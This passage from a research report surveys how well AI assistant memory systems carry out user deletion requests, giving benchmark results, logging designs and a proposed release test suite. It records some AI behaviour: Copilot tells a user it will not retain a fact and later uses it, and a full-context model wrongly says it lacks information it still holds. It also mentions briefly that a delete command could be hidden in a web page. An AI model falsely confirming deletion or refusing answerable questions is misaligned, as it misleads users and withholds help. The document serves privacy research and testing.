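The models rebuilt 62–99% of codes that no longer existed anywhere as a complete string. A tester who searched the store for the full code would have found nothing and concluded that the deletion had worked. The earlier result of 0 out of 50 shows only that Qwen didn't combine parts with those records and questions.

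The zeros in the last column mean that no model produced a full code when the number was missing, but in at least 66% of cases the replies still contained the region and the word. Part of a code may be useless to a thief, but a street name is useful even without the house number, so a test of real personal details should count partial answers.

Finally, Saleh and colleagues deleted each source record together with every summary that had drawn on it, then rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. None of the models returned any of the deleted information. The benchmark had created every derived copy and recorded its origin, so this shows that deletion works when those records are complete. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), the result applies only to systems with complete records and a model that doesn't change, and is not evidence that an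 agent's prompts or learned skills are free of deleted information.

### How far the deletion has to reach

Real summaries reword and leave things out. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the summaries, which makes their result more informative about ordinary products. They planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", from about 5.6 billion possible codes, in long chat histories and compared five ways of responding to a request to forget.

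Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that someone can still extract from one layer of memory after the deletion. The headline figure is the score of the worst layer:

FRS(worst) = max(FRS(messages), FRS(summaries)).

The table gives that figure for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with a memory that stores key facts from each session.

| What the software does when asked to forget | Codes still recoverable |
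|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Removes the code from the original text, but leaves its embedding and the summary | 21% |
| Removes it from the original, recomputes the embedding and writes a new summary from the cleaned text | 0% |
| Removes it from every layer, recomputes the embeddings and drops emptied items | 0% |
| Replaces it with a redaction marker in every layer and recomputes the embeddings | 0% |

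The figure for GPT-4o-mini was almost the same, 22%, when only the original text was cleaned. It was already 21% before any deletion because the summaries omitted most of the codes, so the 22% doesn't mean that deletion worked four times out of five. Where a summary included a code, cleaning the original made no measurable difference.

The figure may be higher for ordinary personal facts, since a summary would probably keep an allergy more often than a random code. In the same study, summaries lost some details that required exact wording, but hardly any facts that could be reworded, such as a preference.

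All three thorough methods reached zero, but the test could not show much difference between them. It used random codes, which nobody can guess from the surrounding words, whereas "the user is allergic to [redacted] and carries an adrenaline pen" still reveals a lot. The researchers also judged success from the model's answers, so they did not test whether an old embedding alone reveals the fact. They ran the deletion test on only 50 chat histories, compared with 500 in their other experiments.

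### Recall by the model and recall by search

A leak can also come from the model itself, if it learned the fact in training. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) show how to tell whether a leak came from the model. They audited a small model trained to look facts up in a database instead of learning them. Each database entry has three parts, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C."

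Each question was asked under three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted and search still on, and with the fact deleted and search off. A correct answer with search off comes from the model itself or a guess. If the answer after the deletion is correct only with search on, something left in the database supplied it.

Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with search off. With search on, it did so 0.7% of the time using its original database and 13.6% of the time using databases that the researchers had filled with reworded entries leading to the same answer. In one case, they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, but the model still answered "Washington, D.C." from a surviving entry on the "seat of government". The phrasing of the question mattered much less than what remained in the database.

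With nothing deleted, the model answered only about 33% of the questions on those databases correctly. The 13.6% it still answered correctly after deletion is therefore roughly two fifths of its original score. Taken alone, 13.6% understates the problem, which is a strong argument for always testing a copy that keeps the fact.

The 0.11% applies to one unusual model with 382 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and doesn't show how much a commercial model has learned. The method is easier to apply to other models. A developer who sees a deleted fact in an answer can turn off search, remove all other memory from the input and ask again. If the fact still appears, and controls that were never exposed to it don't produce it, the developer has to look for the source outside the memory store.

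### Disclosure, write-back and later recall

An assistant might mention the deleted penicillin allergy in an answer (disclosure), the software might save that answer (write-back), and the assistant might bring the allergy up again in a new chat the next month (later recall). These are three different failures, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Saleh and colleagues tested a filter against write-back. When the user deletes a secret, the system keeps a protected digital fingerprint of it to recognize the text later without storing it in readable form. If the assistant tries to save the same text again, the filter blocks it. The table shows how often, in percent, each event occurred with Qwen under more persistent questioning.

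| Condition | Disclosure | Write-back | Later recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record deleted | 73.5 | 73.5 | 51.0 |
| Source record deleted, with write filter | 73.5 | 0 | 68.0 |
| Every recorded derived copy deleted too | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter worked without error but didn't protect anyone, because the summary still contained the code. A developer who counted a leak only when all three events occurred would have reported no leaks. The filter also matches only the exact text, so a paraphrase would pass through it.

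Write-back can still make a surviving fact easier to recall. In a follow-up, Saleh and colleagues took the codes each model had disclosed and compared recall in new sessions with and without write-back. Qwen recalled 64 of 76 codes without it and all 76 with it. Mistral recalled 72 of 74 either way, and Phi-3 recalled all 78 without it and 77 with it.

### Scoring errors that hide leaks

In the table above, later recall was higher with the filter than without it, even though blocking a write should not help a model remember. The likely explanation, and the paper's most useful warning, is an error in how the benchmark read the answers.

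When the researchers first moved the test from Qwen to Mistral and Phi-3, both models scored zero leaks. The instructions told the models to put their answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program looked in another. Nobody kept the full replies from those runs, so what the models disclosed is unknown. In a new run that kept the full replies, both models again scored zero, yet Mistral's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78. Once the instructions matched the scoring program, measured recovery rose to 72% for Mistral and 75% for Phi-3.

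The error could also make leaks look more common. For Qwen, correcting the instructions lowered measured recovery from 70% to 62%. The error could reverse a comparison, too. With the old instructions, write-back seemed to reduce Qwen's recall from 72 of 76 codes to 55, although every reply in both conditions contained the code.

Two checks would have caught this early. A tester should save every reply in full and search it for the secret, whatever the scoring program reports. They should also score the copy that kept the fact. If the scoring finds no leaks in that copy's replies, the questions or the scoring are faulty.

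Testing with only one kind of prompt can also produce a false zero. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini never disclosed a stored code in response to a prompt that imitated a developer's debugging command, but on one set of 100 histories it disclosed 66% of the codes in response to plain questions.

Asking a question only once can also mislead. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but many tests take only the most likely answer because it is repeatable. *Leak@k* (2025) criticizes this practice in tests of whether models have forgotten facts from training. In one example, once a model produced the first digit of a secret number, the remaining digits became much more likely. AfterDeleteBench also took only the most likely answer. Asking more questions added little, since 3,081 of its 3,088 recoveries came on the first question, but its tests did not repeat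 the same question many times with random word choice turned on.

Scoring programs can also report leaks that aren't there, which is another reason for a person to check every apparent leak. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, checked 50 apparent failures of one memory system by hand and found that 30% were scoring errors. Some occurred because a surviving identifier contained the deleted one, as "annabel" contains "anna".

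### Asking the assistant to forget

In all these experiments, the researchers deleted the data themselves, but many users type "please forget that" instead. BEMULA, which Xie and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether such requests work. It contains 50 long invented conversations with 135 forget requests of six types.

| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A physical examination in December 2024 |
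| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a favorite cycling trail |
| A whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at their current address, which they never stated |
| A period | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| A replacement | 21 | The user now prefers Italian restaurants to the kinds they named before |

The researchers tested six memory systems, plus a "full context" design that keeps the whole conversation in the model's input. They used five sets of questions to test what a deletion should and shouldn't change. The table lists each set with the results for LangMem, a memory toolkit for developers, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

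| Question set | What it measures | LangMem, % |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether the system remembers the fact in the version without a forget request | 92.0 |
| Efficacy | Whether it reports the fact as unavailable after the request | 40.6 |
| Robustness | Whether the fact stays hidden from five kinds of attack, including role play and yes-or-no guesses | 35.7 |
| Preservation | Whether it still answers questions about other facts | 74.0 |
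| Relearning | Whether it can learn a new fact of the same kind | 89.5 |

The last four percentages give the overall score:

Score = √(efficacy × robustness) × √(preservation × relearning)

= √(0.406 × 0.357) × √(0.740 × 0.895)

= 0.381 × 0.814 = 0.310, or 31.0 on a scale of 100.

That was the best score of any combination in the study, but it was not clearly better than the full-context design's 28.5 on the same model, because the confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to 7.6.

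Xie and colleagues also counted how many requests passed every question. No system had more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) pass, and most had none. This rule is strict because a request about a single fact involves 11 questions, so a system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 31% of such requests. But no system came near 90% on efficacy or robustness, so strictness is not the main reason for the failures.

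The separate percentages are easy to misread, because a fact that the system never stored usually counts against it. LangMem on GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, had an efficacy of 37.9%, but its retention was 50.4%, so it had stored only about half of the target facts. An attack counts toward robustness only if it succeeds in the version without the forget request, so a robustness of 35.7% doesn't mean that the other 64.3% of attacks extracted the fact. To measure how often deletion fails, a developer should count only the facts the system stored.

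The main reason for the failures is mundane. In most systems, the request never causes anything to be deleted. The researchers deliberately sent it as an ordinary message and never called a delete function, because they wanted to know whether the system would act on its own. What happened next depended on the design:

- The simplest system, which stores messages and searches them, stored the request as one more message. If the user wrote "forget that I had a physical in December 2024", the store now held the fact twice.
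- LightMem merges and updates its notes in a separate process that doesn't run during the conversation, so the request came too late to change them.
- SimpleMem writes notes on each stretch of conversation once and never edits them.
- A-MEM can rewrite an old note when a related message arrives, but it can't delete one.
- Mem0, a widely used memory layer for developers, can delete facts when its software decides to. It seldom did, and its efficacy on GPT-5.6-Luna was 8.5.
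- LangMem can delete notes during a conversation, but only those its search has just retrieved. This ability is off by default, and the researchers had to turn it on.

The full-context design can't delete anything either, so the model could only suppress the fact by following the instruction not to use it. Replacement requests appeared to work much better, with an efficacy of at least 61.9 for every system on the two stronger models, but the old value often remained in the store and attacks recovered it.

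Systems that forgot more often also failed more often on facts they should have kept. On GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem had the highest efficacy of any design but a preservation score of only 20.0. Some of that loss reflects facts it never stored, but LangMem was also the system that deleted a street address when nobody had asked it to. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full-context design failed 81 preservation questions. In 66 of those cases it replied "I don't have that information" even though the information was still in its input, because it had applied a request about one fact to questions about others.

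Longer conversations reduced efficacy. LangMem's efficacy on GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 66.7 in the shortest fifth of conversations to 21.9 in the longest. Each fifth contains only ten conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a test with a dozen short chats would probably overstate how well such a system works.

### Deleting with a command

Mem0 does far better when software calls its delete function directly. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) deleted facts from text-only memory this way and then asked 1,053 direct questions. Mem0 leaked deleted facts in 0.9% of cases, and the other systems that deleted the text did so in 0.3–0.5%. A model that kept all the text but was instructed to forget the facts leaked them in 17.0%. BEMULA used different facts and questions, but the gap between its results and these is wide enough to suggest that Mem0's main problem there was turning a request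 into a call to the delete function. Developers should test that step separately from the deletion itself, because the two need different repairs.

The low figures apply to direct questions about a deleted text. In a further test with 300 facts, Wang and Zhang found that a model could work out 18.3% of the deleted facts from the user's remaining texts alone, and 12.0% from the remaining pictures. In one case, pictures of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast revealed a deleted preference for diving in warm water, although the software had filed those pictures under other facts. The model worked out none of the deleted facts with no pictures and 0.3% with other people's pictures, so guessing and scoring errors explain very little of the 12.0%.

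Deleting the pictures filed under the fact itself reduced recovery from 48.7% to 12.0%. Having a second model search the remaining pictures for clues reduced it further, to 2.0%, but that model marked 21% of the user's remaining pictures for deletion, which few people would accept without seeing them first.

Commands can also affect the wrong item. Yang wrote 385 difficult cases that test memory software through its own delete and update commands. If a system lacked a necessary command, the test recorded "not available" instead of a failure. Three ordinary systems passed between 63% and 68% of the cases, and they made opposite mistakes. Mem0 matches by meaning and passed only 12 of 39 cases in which two identifiers looked alike, such as deleting one email address while keeping a similar one. Yang's own system, Lethe, matches by wording and passed 32 of the 39. But it passed only 2 of 38 cases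 in which the same identifier appeared with different spacing or capitals, while Mem0 passed 18.

Adding a language model to interpret each command raised Lethe's pass rate from 63% to 92%. Yang has a stake in this result, and the same language model had drafted many of the cases. The improvement was smaller, 12 to 18 percentage points, on 77 cases that outsiders wrote. The test also checks only the ten items that a search returns, so deleted text that no longer comes up may still be in storage.

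### What the results say about commercial assistants

None of these researchers tested the memory of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, so their percentages are not failure rates for those products. BEMULA used recent models, but with open memory software. AfterDeleteBench used small open models, and the database audit used a much smaller one. A commercial assistant may delete data better than any of these systems, or it may keep more hidden copies.

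The use of invented facts also limits what we can conclude from the results. Like canaries, the random codes used by Chen et al. and Saleh et al. make leaks easy to prove. But real users more often want to delete mentions of an illness or a quarrel, which software can reword in many ways, and a test built on exact codes would miss the reworded versions. BEMULA uses more realistic facts, but one set of programs generated all its conversations.

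AfterDeleteBench probably differs most from commercial assistants in its lineage records. In the benchmark, one program made every summary from a known list of messages. A commercial assistant may update a profile from hundreds of chats over several years, and its developers may no longer know which sentence came from which chat. The benchmark's perfect result after deleting every recorded copy shows what a provider could achieve with complete records, which it may not have.

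BEMULA's finding may also apply less directly to ChatGPT, which OpenAI says has a built-in way to act on forget requests. But the earlier finding that ChatGPT kept a fact after being asked to forget it suggests that the problem isn't limited to open software.

The kinds of failure found in these tests carry over best to other products. In working systems whose contents they could inspect, researchers found a summary that survived deletion, a reworded entry, a request that triggered no deletion, and a scoring program that looked in the wrong place. A provider could check its own product for all of these in a way that outsiders can't. If it quotes a benchmark score instead, the tested version may not have had the same settings as the one customers use. LangMem's result, for instance, depended on a feature that is normally off.

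### A minimum test suite for a release

A developer could start with the following tests before each release. The tests use only invented facts, including preferences and events as well as random codes, and keep each fact in its own memory store.

| Test | What the tester does | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Questions the copy that kept the fact. | The fact comes out. If not, it doesn't count toward the total. |
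| Delete button | Deletes the fact as a user would, reads the store, then asks direct questions, indirect questions and yes-or-no guesses, several times each. | No copy in the store and no leak in any reply. |
| Request in conversation | Asks the assistant to forget, in several phrasings, and checks the log of deletions. | The assistant confirms a deletion only if it took place. |
| Derived copies | Lets summaries and background processes run before the deletion and again after it, then opens a new session. | The fact is still gone, including its parts. |
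| Similar facts | Stores a near match, such as an email address that differs by one letter. | The near match survives, and the assistant still answers questions about it. |
| Relearning | States a new fact of the same kind. | The assistant remembers it. |
| Planted fault | Runs the suite on a version that deletes only the original message. | The suite fails that version. |

The last test checks whether the suite can catch a known fault. Testers can deliberately build a system that uses Chen and colleagues' second method, which cleans only the original text. If the suite passes that system, it would also pass a real product with the same defect.

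A reasonable pass rule is no leaks among at least 300 facts that passed the storage test, which puts the true leak rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For the similar facts, the rule could allow one loss in 300, which keeps the upper bound on the loss rate below 2%. A single false confirmation in conversation should fail the release, because a user who has been told that a fact is gone has no reason to check again. The results should also give the number of other unsuccessful requests, since a user who is told that a deletion failed can still try the settings.

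These limits apply to each route separately. If a product's delete button works but its conversational route doesn't, each should get its own result rather than an average. If the product stores pictures or files, those need the same tests.

The developer should run the whole suite again after changing the underlying model, even if the memory software stays the same. LangMem's preservation score was 20.0 with GPT-5.6-Luna and 74.0 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

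## Building memory so that deletion can be carried out and checked

When a user deletes an allergy from an assistant's memory, the software can find a summary that repeats it only if it recorded which messages the model read when writing that summary. Developers therefore have to make most decisions about deletion before any user requests one. They must decide what to store, what to log about its origin, how to match a request to records, what to remove or rebuild, and how to keep the fact from coming back. Ohrimenko's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* shows what happens in three commercial assistants when developers have not made these choices, and proposes a system that implements them.

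### Three deletions that left the fact behind

Ohrimenko ran the demonstrations in August 2026. In ChatGPT, a user stated a fact and asked ChatGPT to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next interaction. Users cannot delete one ChatGPT message without deleting the whole conversation. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user removed a sensitive fact from the saved memories and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then referred to it in a later answer because the chat still contained it.

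Gemini lets users delete single messages. In one conversation, a user told Gemini that they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, whether they could swim there, and which museums to visit. They deleted the four messages up to and including Gemini's reply naming the Seine in Paris. Two later replies remained, one about swimming in the Seine and one recommending the Louvre and the Musée d'Orsay. When the user asked for a job application that named their preferred city, Gemini wrote that it was Paris. The conversation took place outside France, so the user's internet connection doesn't explain the answer.

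These are single examples, so they don't establish a failure rate. Copilot's behavior fits Microsoft's documentation, which treats chat history and saved memories separately. The Gemini case is more troubling because the user had deleted every message that mentioned Paris by name and had no obvious reason to delete the others.

### Everything a message may have reached

Ohrimenko defines deletion by what the model had in front of it. The context of a reply is the set of messages that the software gave the model when it wrote that reply. The dependence set of a message *m* contains *m* itself, every reply that had *m* in its context, every reply that had one of those replies in its context, and so on:

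Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ ⋃ Dep(*m′*), over every reply *m′* whose context included *m*.

A deletion of *m* is correct if nothing in Dep(*m*) remains in the history and everything else does.

The paper's main example is a conversation of eight messages, with the user's messages odd-numbered and the model's replies even-numbered. Message 1 states that the user lives in Paris, and message 2 repeats it. A reader could work out the city from replies 4 and 8. If the software gave the model message 1 for replies 2, 4 and 8, but only message 5 for reply 6, the dependence set of message 1 is {1, 2, 4, 8}, and reply 6 can stay when message 1 is deleted. If the software had sent the whole conversation every time, reply 6 would also belong to the set, whatever it was about.

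Some systems send the model only the most recent messages, but information from older messages can persist through the model's replies. In a second version of the conversation, the model received the last five messages each time. It wrote reply 8 from messages 3 to 7, so message 1 was no longer included. But reply 4 was, and the model had received message 1 when it wrote that reply. The user's location therefore reached reply 8 through reply 4, and it could be passed along indefinitely in the same way.

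A sliding window also increases how much has to be deleted. The window for reply 6 covered messages 1 to 5, so under the definition reply 6 also depends on message 1, although the paper's worked example omits this dependency. If every reply has the previous exchange in its context, deleting one message means deleting every later reply.

The definition is deliberately strict about replies, but it does not cover links between the user's own messages. For example, "I usually run next to the river Seine" is not in the dependence set of "I live in Paris", because the user wrote both. Deleting a message together with its dependence set removes every reply that the model wrote with that message in its context, directly or through other replies. This guarantee holds only if the log of contexts is complete and the deletion request identified the right message.

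### Choosing what the model sees

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, sits between the user and a model that keeps no memory. It stores each message separately. When the user asks a new question, DeLLM retrieves up to five stored messages that are similar enough to the question and sends the model only those. It then logs links from those messages and the question to the reply. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the links to every reply that depends on them, and removes both the messages and the replies. It does not store the deletion request, because a later search could retrieve it and send the deleted fact back to the model.

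Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with two other models. One kept the whole conversation and was instructed to remove things on request, and the other had no memory. One test used invented personal facts, and the other used facts about fictional authors. The table gives the percentage of questions about deleted facts that each system still answered correctly.

| Facts and model | Whole conversation, asked to forget | DeLLM | No memory |
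|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts, gpt-4.1-nano | 96 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Personal facts, gpt-5-nano | 98.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Fictional authors, gpt-4.1-nano | 70 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Fictional authors, gpt-5-nano | 95 | 37.5 | 35 |

DeLLM scored close to a model with no memory in every row. On questions about the authors, it scored 37.5%, while a model with no memory scored 35% by guessing. With gpt-5-nano, the whole-conversation system scored 89% on these questions before the deletion requests and higher after them, probably because each request repeated the fact to be forgotten.

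On questions about 100 long conversations, DeLLM, with its smaller context, scored 5 to 7 points below the model that received everything. In the test with the fictional authors, it scored higher, by 21 points with one model and 2 with the other, probably because irrelevant messages no longer interfered with the model's answers.

After the deletions, DeLLM answered questions about the remaining facts at least as well as before. This result is only partly reassuring because the questions concerned facts that the user had stated, and DeLLM never deletes a user's message merely because it depends on another. It does delete replies that depend on deleted messages, such as a travel plan that the model drafted knowing where the user lived. None of the tests measured how much users would miss those replies.

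### What to log, and what it costs

Deleting by dependence treats every reply that saw a message as tainted, even if the model made no use of it. This matters most for summaries, which draw on many messages at once. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured the cost. If a user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, a summary or note that drew on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

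(1 − *p*)^*f*.

When 1% of messages are deleted, a note that drew on 4 messages survives 96% of the time, and one that drew on 100 survives 37% of the time. The number of source messages grows quickly in practice, because a new summary inherits all the sources of the old summaries the model read while writing it. In a run on ten long conversations, the average note drew on about 180 messages, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the notes.

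Logging only the messages that seem to have influenced each note keeps the log short, but deletion can then miss notes that reveal what was deleted. Ameur and colleagues tried this by recording, for each note, the three items in the context that resembled it most. They planted 35 secrets in a set of conversations and deleted the messages that stated them. With the short log, the deletion erased 56 items but left notes that revealed the topics of 3 secrets. With a log of everything the model had seen, it erased 526 items and left no such notes. When they used the short log with a larger model, the topics of 13 out of 71 secrets were still readable after deletion.

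A better way to limit how much a deletion erases is to show the model less when it writes notes. When the same larger model took notes from four consecutive messages at a time and never read its earlier notes, deleting 1% of messages erased only 3.8% of the notes. In tests with a smaller model, these notes also led to better answers than summaries of whole sessions did. Such notes can't record a pattern that emerges over months, but they reduce the loss so much that working from a few messages at a time seems the right default for a product that promises deletion.

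Software can also regenerate summaries from the messages that remain after a deletion. With one model, deleting 1% of messages cut the score for answers, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 28.5 to 16.1. Summarizing the affected sessions again brought it back to 26.9. Ohrimenko suggests doing the same for the profiles that ChatGPT and Copilot keep, by logging which messages went into each summary and regenerating the summary when one of those messages is deleted.

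### Matching a request to records

A complete log is no help if the software starts from the wrong message. A delete button is attached to a particular record, so matching it is easy. For a typed request such as "forget where I live", the software has to search for the message, which requires a cutoff for how similar a message must be to the request.

Ohrimenko tested deletion by similarity alone on 20 of the invented people. With a loose cutoff, the model still answered 9% of the questions about deleted facts, and its score on the facts it should have kept fell from 100% to 86%. Loosening the cutoff further, until it deleted as thoroughly as DeLLM, lowered the score on kept facts to 25.8%. The right cutoff also varied with the material. One setting left about 50% of the deleted personal facts answerable, but only 18% in a different set of conversations. Zhang and colleagues found a related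 problem in MemCut, where the search often missed the evidence altogether.

Ohrimenko proposes that the software show the user what it is about to delete, including the dependent replies and the reason for each, and ask for confirmation, as computers commonly do with files. This would catch both kinds of mistake. It would also help against an attacker who hides a delete command in a web page, which becomes a risk once the model can call the delete function. But the list might be long, and it puts the sensitive messages back on the screen.

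A smaller problem is that DeLLM deletes whole messages. If someone mentioned an allergy in a page of travel plans, deleting the allergy would also delete the plans. Storing each sentence separately would prevent that, but the software would then have to track how the sentences depend on one another.

### Fading, marking and erasing

Many systems rely on decay, which makes a stored record harder to find but does not remove it. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, found this to be the usual approach. According to *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory that includes images, repeatedly recalling a record may reverse the decay. A user who kept checking whether an assistant still remembered something could therefore keep it retrievable. Decay helps reduce clutter, but it does not guarantee that a record is deleted when a user asks.

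Marking a record as removed is a stronger measure, and Ohrimenko accepts it as deletion if the model never receives the record again, but that condition is hard to meet. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems with facts marked as revoked, and none withheld them in every case. One system was safe or unsafe depending on a single search setting. A mark protects the user only if every route to the data checks it, including routes that a developer adds later.

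Erasing a memory means deleting every copy the software keeps, and some copies are easy to miss. Ameur and colleagues read the code of Mem0, the memory layer for developers, and found that its delete command writes the old text of the deleted memory into a history table. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. Each store deletes its own copies, and the software then searches the stores again to confirm that the copies are gone. It records the deletion as complete only if every store passes. The procedure does not cover backups or copies on other machines.

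Encryption can make deleted data unreadable even in those backups. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, encrypts every item and computes each summary's key from the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Deleting a message destroys the means of computing its key, so all copies of the message and of the summaries that drew on it immediately become unreadable, without the software having to find them.

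Ameur and colleagues tested this against an attacker who had every file and all the current keys. Of 71 planted secrets, the attacker recovered 70 after an ordinary deletion and 67 when each item had an independent key, because the model had copied most secrets into its notes. With Linera, the attacker recovered none. The guarantee is mathematical, but it holds only if there is a full log of what the model read and nobody has kept an old copy of the master key. A provider that backs up its keys alongside its data would lose the protection. The scheme also doesn't cover another message in which the user repeated the secret.

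### Replaying a session without the fact

Even when a fact is completely deleted from the memory store, it can remain in a conversation that is still open. An assistant working on a long task keeps a summary of earlier steps, a plan for the next ones, and a cache of numbers that the model computed while reading the text, so that it doesn't have to reread everything. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, aim to leave all three as they would have been if the assistant had never received the fact.

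If the fact to be deleted entered a session of *T* steps at step τ, it had no effect on anything before τ. Yao and colleagues' method therefore restores the state just before τ, removes the fact from the input, and reruns the remaining *T* − τ + 1 steps. For a password pasted at step 18 of 20, that means rerunning 3 steps instead of 20. They also prove that, without a way to tell which later steps the fact affected, no exact method can rerun fewer steps in the worst case.

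They compared this replay with simpler methods in three sets of simulated tasks, using open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The last column of the table covers cases where the assistant chose between two similar companies after the user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. An assistant that had never been given the objection avoided that company 32% of the time.

| What the software does | Leaks in an ordinary task, % | Leaks under six kinds of question, % | Avoids the company, % |
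|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deletes the memory record only | 86–100 | not reported | 100 |
| Instructs the model to forget | 0–72 | 100 | 100 |
| Deletes the source, keeps summaries and plans | 39–94 | 73–97 | 80 |
| Replays from before the fact | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Deleting the memory record changed nothing because the test continued in the same session, which already contained the fact. This is a warning about open conversations and does not show what would happen in a new chat. The last column is the more important result. Most of the assistants kept obeying the withdrawn objection but none stated it, so a test that only searched their answers for it would have passed them all.

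The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The model must produce the same output from the same input, or at least use the same random choices. Later inputs must be the same as they would have been without the deleted fact. And the assistant must not have done anything irreversible, such as sending an email. The second assumption fails easily in conversation. If the assistant recommended the Louvre because it knew about Paris and the user answered "the Louvre sounds good", the replay would remove the recommendation but keep the user's answer.

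Yao and colleagues also tried a shortcut, deleting only the fact's own entries from the cache. The fact still leaked in 13% to 93% of sessions, depending on the tasks, because the model had used it to compute neighboring entries.

### Deleting from the model's stored attention data

Ramesh's *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, which supplied the earlier example about the four bikes, describes a more refined version of that shortcut. When a model reads a conversation, it computes a row of numbers for each piece of text and uses those rows when it writes. Ramesh's system, GemmaSV, labels every row in the long-range memory of Google's open model Gemma 3 with the exchange it came from. It also adds a gate that gives each row a weight to increase or reduce that row's influence. To delete an exchange, the software excludes its rows and recalculates the weights of the rest, without changing the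 model's own parameters.

The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed a fixed cap, which limits how much the software can delete. With ten rows and the setting used in the study, the cap is 1/7. Deleting two rows leaves eight, whose weights can total at most 8/7, so they can still add up to 1. Deleting four leaves six, whose weights can total at most 6/7, so the software has to rebuild the memory by running the model on the shortened conversation. In general, it can delete at most 30% of the rows under one gate without a rebuild.

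Ramesh checks each deletion against two references, and the distinction between them is useful for other systems too. A local refit independently recalculates the weights on the remaining rows, which shows whether the software carried out the deletion as designed. A full rebuild runs the model again on the conversation without the deleted exchange, which shows how far the edited memory is from one that never included it. The edited memory agreed almost perfectly with the refit but not fully with the rebuild, because the model had computed later rows from a conversation that still contained the deleted exchange.

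In 96 long conversations, the deleted answer came out 15 times with the edited memory, 13 times with the rebuilt memory, and 54 times with instructions to forget. The edit therefore removed most of what a questioner could get. These conversations were an easier test than real ones, however, because the text after the deleted exchange came from unrelated sources and did not build on it.

An attacker who could read the model's probabilities did better than one who could only ask it questions. Ramesh's attack tried to tell edited memory from memory that had never held the record, using 16 records. Given one of each, it would pick out the edited memory about 67% of the time for a typical record, compared with 50% for guessing, and it scored above 50% on every record. When Ramesh pooled the scores of all the records, the figure fell to about 52%, so a tester who reported only the pooled result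 would have missed the leak. In a smaller test, the edit also made some deleted answers less likely than if the model had never seen them, which could reveal that something was missing.

The gate made the 4-billion-parameter model 1.9% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. It made a smaller model 3.7% worse and a larger one with the same settings 11.7% worse. In a timing test, an edit took about 25 seconds, while the unmodified model reread the shortened conversation in 0.7 seconds. Ramesh timed an unoptimized version, but for now a developer who can have the model reread the conversation has little reason to edit the rows. If the ownership labels are right, the method guarantees a correct local edit, but it doesn't guarantee that the result matches a memory that never held the exchange. The transcript also has to be deleted separately.

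### Keeping the fact from coming back

A deleted fact can return when software saves an answer that repeats it, rebuilds a profile from old chats, or recovers from a crash by processing old messages again. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a memory system for coding assistants. A language model proposes facts, and fixed rules decide which to accept and what to delete. Each fact belongs to a named slot, such as "payments-service/database", which also keeps its earlier values.

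When a user asks LEDGER to forget something, the software finds the slots that the request concerns and erases every value they have held, including disputed ones. It leaves a tombstone, a marker that records the deletion of the slot's contents but not what they were. In the version that also stores raw messages, it then removes:

- every message that stated or mentions an erased value;
- every earlier message that names the slot;
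- every earlier message from the assistant that names the service or person concerned.

Finally, it blocks the identifiers of the removed messages, so the software can't process those messages again after a crash. The user can still state the fact again, because a new message has a new identifier.

Islam and colleagues tested deletion requests that described a fact without pointing to a specific message. With LEDGER, the deleted value never reached the model. It reached the model in 18 test questions with Mem0, and in 46 when the model received the whole history. However, the five test histories contained at most 35 deletions in total, so LEDGER's true failure rate could still be several percent.

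The guarantee is that no value from before the request comes back, even in answers about the past. It holds if the model recorded each fact correctly and the software matched the request to the right slots. The second condition is a weakness, since 20 of LEDGER's 47 wrong answers to ordinary questions came from failing to link a question to its slot. For example, one request for "where does it publish its events" failed to reach the slot for the message queue. Islam and colleagues also point out that a message stays in storage if the model never recorded its fact and it names neither the slot nor an erased value. The system cannot delete old snapshots, cached responses or logs.

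Blocking a message's identifier stops that message from returning, but not a paraphrase of it. The filter that Saleh and colleagues tested recognizes the deleted text itself, wherever it comes from, and would presumably also stop a user who wanted to restate the fact. Either kind of block works only as long as the software keeps its list. *MMLA* (2026), a proposed memory design, says that once the software clears out its tombstones (markers for deleted data), it can't permanently prevent old data from returning unless a separate list of deletions survives.

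### Choosing between the options

None of these methods removes a fact from a model's trained weights. For memory stored outside the model, the main options compare as follows.

| Option | What it guarantees | What must be true | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to forget | Nothing about storage | The model obeys, however someone asks | Every copy remains, and the instruction may repeat the fact |
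| Delete the source record | The original is out of the live database | The request found the right record | Summaries and replies remain |
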